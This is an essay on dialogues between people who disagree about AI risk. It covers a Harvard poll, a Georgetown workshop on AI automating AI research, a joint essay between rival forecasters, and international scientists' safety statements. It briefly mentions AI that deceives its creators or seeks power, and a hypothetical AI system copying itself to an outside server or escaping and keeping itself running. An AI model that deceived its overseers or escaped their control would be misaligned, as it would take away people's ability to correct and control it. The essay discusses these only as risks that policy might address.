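The Harvard event of March 2026 is weaker counterevidence than it seems. After a talk and a conversation lasting less than an hour, the audience's mean estimate rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change because Kestin and Soares offered people ranges to choose from, and the median moved up by one range.

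People who knew less about the subject moved much more:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity was unrelated to people's estimates before the event but was related to them afterwards. The simplest explanation is that newcomers heard arguments they hadn't considered, while the others had already taken them into account. Newcomers may also defer more readily to a confident speaker, and the share of the whole audience who felt very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%. Since nobody gave a talk for the other side, we can't tell from the poll whether newcomers learned from the arguments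 or deferred to the speaker, and a skeptical speaker might have moved them in the opposite direction.

It helps explain the 2023 exchange, whose participants were much more like the people in the bottom two rows. Many of the skeptics had already argued about AI for four months in the tournament, and the concerned participants had worked on the subject or thought about it for years.

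## Closed workshops and joint statements on AI

Some of the people who met at Georgetown University in July 2025 had public positions on AI to defend, unlike most of the skeptics in the 2023 exchange. The participants spent a day and a half in a closed workshop discussing what will happen as AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI. The workshop produced a report and helped start a joint essay by well-known writers with very different views of AI's long-term future.

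### A day and a half at Georgetown

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown, invited people from leading AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups to a workshop. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) lists 20 people as authors or in its acknowledgements. They include Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who expects AI to transform the world soon, and Sayash Kapoor, who, with Arvind Narayanan, sees AI as "normal technology".

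Many names are therefore public, but remarks in the published account appear without the speakers' names. For example, an unnamed employee of an AI company described using internal AI tools to build about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Toner and colleagues write that private conversations confirmed that the companies' heavy use of their own AI is "real and widespread, not merely marketing hype". Confidentiality should help people share such information, though the companies had already published similar accounts.

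Participants broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, is possible and that people should start preparing now. They disagreed widely about how likely it is and how it ranks among AI's other risks. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards systems far more capable than people, or slower progress that levels off while people are still better at some important things.

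A person can call an event possible and still give it a 0.1% chance, so participants conceded little by agreeing on possibility. Agreeing to prepare could be a bigger concession, but the workshop didn't settle on strong policy recommendations, so nobody had to say how much preparation they would pay for. Participants were most interested in getting companies to disclose more about how they use AI in research. They differed on whether disclosure should be mandatory and whether it should be public. Strict legal requirements could backfire, because companies that now share some information with officials informally might leave future disclosure decisions to their lawyers.

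Toner and colleagues don't describe a mediator or report private forecasts from before and after the workshop, so we can't tell whether anyone's beliefs changed. The workshop did produce an unusually clear account of why they might not have.

### Why new data may not settle the matter

Participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four:

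| Picture | As AI takes over research tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, and remaining obstacles soon fall | AI far surpasses people |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but improvements become too hard to find | Abilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and hold up everything else | Manageable progress, with people closely involved |
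| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Possibly fast progress, with people still central |

AI progress can look the same at first whether it is going to explode or fizzle out. Suppose that in both cases researchers take 12 months to double the ability of their AI systems, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If every doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every doubling takes three times as much work, the second will take 18 months and the third 27.

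Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science about how much a whole process speeds up when part of it becomes faster. If AI did 80% of AI research instantly, the other 20% would take as long as before, so research would be at most five times as fast. At 95%, the limit would be 20 times. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether the last few tasks are like the ones AI has already taken over.

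Each camp can explain away the other's evidence. When the workshop met, leading AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted that the models would soon catch up. Likewise, when people who expect fast progress cite the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, people who expect slow progress can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only getting closer to the hard ones.

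Both camps expect AI to do more research tasks over the next few years, so neither will learn much from seeing this happen. The most informative tasks, such as choosing what to investigate, may be among the last that AI learns. Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little sign of progress on these tasks until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest watching how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them.

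Their pessimism applies less to another dispute at the workshop. Some participants thought it obvious that an AI system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need costly new data and a lot of trial and error in every new field. Researchers can measure how many examples a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task and how well training in simulation carries over to real work. As in an adversarial collaboration, both camps should first write down what each result would mean, so that Ines can't easily call a skill trivial once AI has acquired it.

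### The joint essay

In April 2025, Larsen and Kapoor each published a widely read account of AI's future with co-authors. Larsen's, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in theirs that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. At the workshop, Larsen, Kapoor and the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any.

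Carlini brought together a group that also included Narayanan and two more members of the *AI 2027* team, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. He wrote a first draft based on what the others had told him at the workshop and elsewhere. They revised it several times until it represented their views, and published it in Asterisk in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The process resembles a mediator's single-text procedure, though Carlini was also one of the authors.

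Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had already taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year. They found it much easier to understand people when talking live. They also found it easier to ask stupid questions, because participants could edit the conversations before publication. Their experience with editing is first-hand evidence for privacy, though the benefit differs from the one in the economic models, where privacy helps people admit a change of mind.

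They were less happy with written argument. Scott Alexander, another member of the *AI 2027* team, had replied to them at length, but they felt that he mostly talked past them. He treated self-improving AI as a crux, while they had hardly discussed it because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, where better software can't remove them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to being called AI skeptics, because they expect AI to have profound effects. None of the essay's 11 clauses gives a probability of catastrophe, so the essay can't show whether the two sides came any closer on that question.

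### Testing the essay for blandness

Nobody recorded beforehand which statements the six would sign, but their earlier publications give a rough idea of whether both sides would have accepted each clause in April 2025. "Strong AGI" here means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

| Clause | Already acceptable to both? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | Doubtful | The AI Futures Project called AI "profoundly abnormal" |
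| 2. Strong AGI within ten years would not be normal | Yes | This nearly follows from the definition |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Probably | Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if abilities grow fast |
| 4. AI may still fail at mundane tasks in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't have arrived | No | Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Yes | Narayanan and Kapoor had compared it to electricity |
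| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Probably | It supports both better alignment and outside controls |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems | Yes | It covers only current AI |
| 8. Developers should have to be open about safety, with audits and protection for whistleblowers | Probably | It helps in either future |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Yes | It costs neither side much |
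| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Probably | The text adds that nobody should force AI into everything |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Yes | Nobody has to expect one in order to agree |

The fourth clause reflects a real change of belief. In April, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, meaning he thought strong AGI was at least as likely as not to arrive before 2029. By November his median was 2030, Lifland's had moved from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. All three had moved towards the other side, but they credited events and a better forecasting model, not the talks.

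The first clause is harder to interpret. In its earlier rebuttal of Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argued that AI appears to be spreading faster than any previous technology, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Yet in the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed that AI's spread through the economy would "continue to be fairly gradual". They may have changed their minds, or accepted loose wording because they care mainly about what follows strong AGI. Alexander, whom Narayanan and Kapoor credit with the rebuttal, didn't sign the essay.

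The other nine clauses mostly record agreement that already existed. The organisers of the search had expected strong near-term disagreements, so the talks probably reduced perceived disagreement, at least for the three who were present, which is useful but not the same as beliefs converging.

Some of the clauses would still be controversial elsewhere. Many opponents of regulation would oppose requiring AI companies to be open about their safety measures, and some people who want to halt AI development would object to calling the spread of AI generally good. A government could also turn the eighth clause into law, but not the fifth.

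### Agreed forecasts and actual events

The six agreed that in early 2029 the world would probably still look much as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about science has already proved wrong. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that in October an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an unexpectedly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem.

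Even counting only its mathematical results, AI made discoveries in 2026 that all six had thought unlikely before 2029, though someone could reply that the six didn't mean mathematics and theoretical computer science when they said science. The evidence from biology is less clear. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found a new enzyme system in DNA databases. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), a former Copenhagen researcher objected that the university's team had already made essentially the same finding, and suspected that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

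They did better on benchmarks. They had thought it possible that AI would match the best humans by 2027 or 2028 even on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that was still in preparation. In November 2026, an OpenAI model scored 100% on it in a set-up adapted for the company's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. But a forecast that something is "possible" is hard to prove wrong, and so is their statement that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

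People tend to trust a claim more when opponents agree on it, which is reasonable if the opponents could have made different mistakes. Here both sides were looking at the same AI systems and recent trends. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after strong AGI, so their disagreement did little to protect against a shared mistake about the years before it.

The discoveries probably won't settle the larger dispute either. Martin can say that AI has now shown the creativity that people once called the main obstacle to automated research. Ines can say that a skeptic would expect AI to succeed first in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof, and that running a hospital is different. Toner and colleagues described this difficulty.

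Near-term agreement also makes it harder to find a crux. If both sides expect much the same world until 2029, ordinary events before then can't show which of them is right about 2040. The essay reports ongoing joint work on measures that might distinguish the two futures earlier.

### Scientists from rival countries

Track II talks on AI have mostly brought together people from different countries, especially the United States and China. Some have gone on for a long time. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features a participant in one on AI and national security that had been running for seven years. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) deal more directly with catastrophic risk. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in 2023. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* describes four meetings, each of which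 produced a joint statement:

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Global coordination on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, evidence of safety before release, and research on checking safety claims |
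| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that states can verify, and systems that are safe by design |

The signatories are mainly senior AI scientists and governance experts, with a few people from companies such as Anthropic, ByteDance and Zhipu AI. The published list does not include Narayanan, Kapoor or the skeptic Yann LeCun. A skeptic could have attended and refused to sign, but skeptics were evidently not one of the sides these meetings tried to bring together.

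This probably follows from their purpose. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advise organisers of such talks to choose people who want to solve the problem and will engage constructively. (Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS.) This advice is sensible when the participants are scientists who already share a worry and need to cooperate across a political divide. An organiser who applied it to the dispute over AI risk might exclude Ines, because she doubts that the problem exists.

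The Venice text shows the effect. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) starts from the premise that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It calls on states to prepare for advanced AI "regardless of their development timescale", which lets people with very different timelines sign. Ines would probably refuse, because the statement also calls for developers to give a quantitative argument that their most advanced systems are safe, and proposes safety research funds that would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI development. So the text is substantive by the standards of the wider field, although most of the people in Venice could perhaps have signed it before they arrived.

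The statements are not binding. They mostly set out what states and companies should do, and the scientists who sign them can't make either comply. But the scientists can take their requests to people with power, and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai they presented their text to officials or policymakers. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, Track II statements have informed later official negotiations.

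It is difficult to know how much the workshops and statements contributed to government action. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Venice scientists had asked for incident reporting two years earlier. But the governments may have started with incident reporting because it is easy. Experts surveyed in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues) put it among the most feasible kinds of cooperation, since it doesn't require anyone to share sensitive technical details.

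Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House norm against attributing remarks. Apart from any effect on candour, they argue, it prevents opponents from rejecting a proposal because of who first suggested it. They are less sure about hiding who attended, since secrecy protects participants whose colleagues might call them disloyal, but naming participants makes the results more credible. They suggest naming only the participants who are comfortable with it.

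Secrecy and reputation were concerns for earlier scientific meetings. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, thought that inviting journalists made its recommendations more legitimate, because the public could see it wasn't "a secretive meeting of scientists". At the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, a major donor's apparent sympathy for communism damaged the meetings' credibility in the United States. Open Philanthropy's funding of the 2023 exchange could raise similar doubts among AI skeptics.

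The guide also describes a technique that a mediator could use with Ines and Martin. Peter Jones, a Track II practitioner, once worked with two groups that were deadlocked because each saw its own side's politics as messy and the other's as orderly, and so waited for the other to act first. He broke the deadlock by pointing this out. Skeptics may similarly see the concerned as one organised movement, and the concerned may see skeptics as speaking for industry, while each side knows how much its own members disagree.

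### Agreeing on action without agreeing on reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes agreements that leave the deepest questions open. He observes that judges with different fundamental principles can still agree on the result of a case and on modest reasons for it. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. He sees such agreements as a source of social stability and a way for people with different views to show each other respect.

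Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea to AI policy, where people focused on present harms and people focused on long-term dangers often worked separately. According to their summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the two groups could cooperate on projects that serve both without first settling their underlying disagreement. For example, Ines and Martin could both support a law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Ines might want it so that employees can reveal that a product discriminates against customers, and Martin so that they can reveal a secret intelligence explosion. They could agree on the full text of the law even if their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of 300.

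Researchers can agree on what to study in the same way. In April 2025, over 100 experts from 11 countries met in Singapore and agreed on priorities for technical safety research, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. People with different estimates of the risk can all think that researchers should learn how to keep AI systems under control.

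Narayanan and Kapoor go further and consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs. They argue that even measures everyone supports will be very hard to put into practice, and that if people can't manage those, there is little hope for the radical measures some of the concerned want. This is a good reason to start with the measures everyone supports, but Martin could fairly reply that working on them might use up the time available for the radical ones.

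The value of an agreement depends heavily on how specific it is. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on particular practices from agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech". An abstract phrase can help people found a state, because courts will later decide what it means. A dialogue on AI has no court, so if Ines and Martin agree only that AI should stay "under human control", they still have to do the difficult work of deciding what that means.

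That phrase already causes confusion. A commentary in DigiChina's *Forum* on a speech by Xi Jinping calls what appears to be his first mention of the risk of losing control of AI welcome, but says China's leaders probably do not mean what AI safety researchers mean. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggests a broader meaning that includes preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. An American safety researcher and a Chinese official could therefore sign the same statement about human control while wanting different laws.

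Stix and Maas acknowledge these limits in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They call such an agreement a stopgap, best suited to cases where people need to act soon and are unlikely to agree on theory. They admit that this assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people would dispute. They also warn that careless drafting produces sentences such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which add to the many existing principles but have little effect on policy.

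A stronger objection is that these agreements hide the dispute. The New Republic's *The Age of Mixed Results*, a critical review of a later book by Sunstein, argues that judges owe the public an account of their reasons. Reasons also help people decide what to do when circumstances change. Suppose Ines and Martin both support compulsory incident reports, and a company then reports that an AI system copied itself to an outside server. Ines wants engineers to fix the fault, while Martin wants governments to stop the company from training larger models. Their agreement doesn't help a minister choose between these responses, and the minister may have assumed the experts had settled the matter.

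The joint essay in Asterisk largely avoids this problem because it includes its authors' reservations. They all agree, for example, that people shouldn't rely on alignment alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help to manage AI's effects, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Readers can see where the agreement would break down, much as readers of the 2021 climate assessment could see the disputed ice-sheet estimate next to the agreed range. The Venice statement includes no reservations, so readers can't tell how much its signatories disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

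In a joint text, Ines and Martin could follow each measure they both support with the further step each would want and the evidence that would justify it. Ines might write that she would support limits on training if two independent laboratories showed that an AI system could escape and keep itself running. Martin might write that he would drop his demand for limits if AI systems passed specified safety tests for several years while becoming more capable. Neither would have to change a forecast to write this, and later readers could check whether they kept their word.
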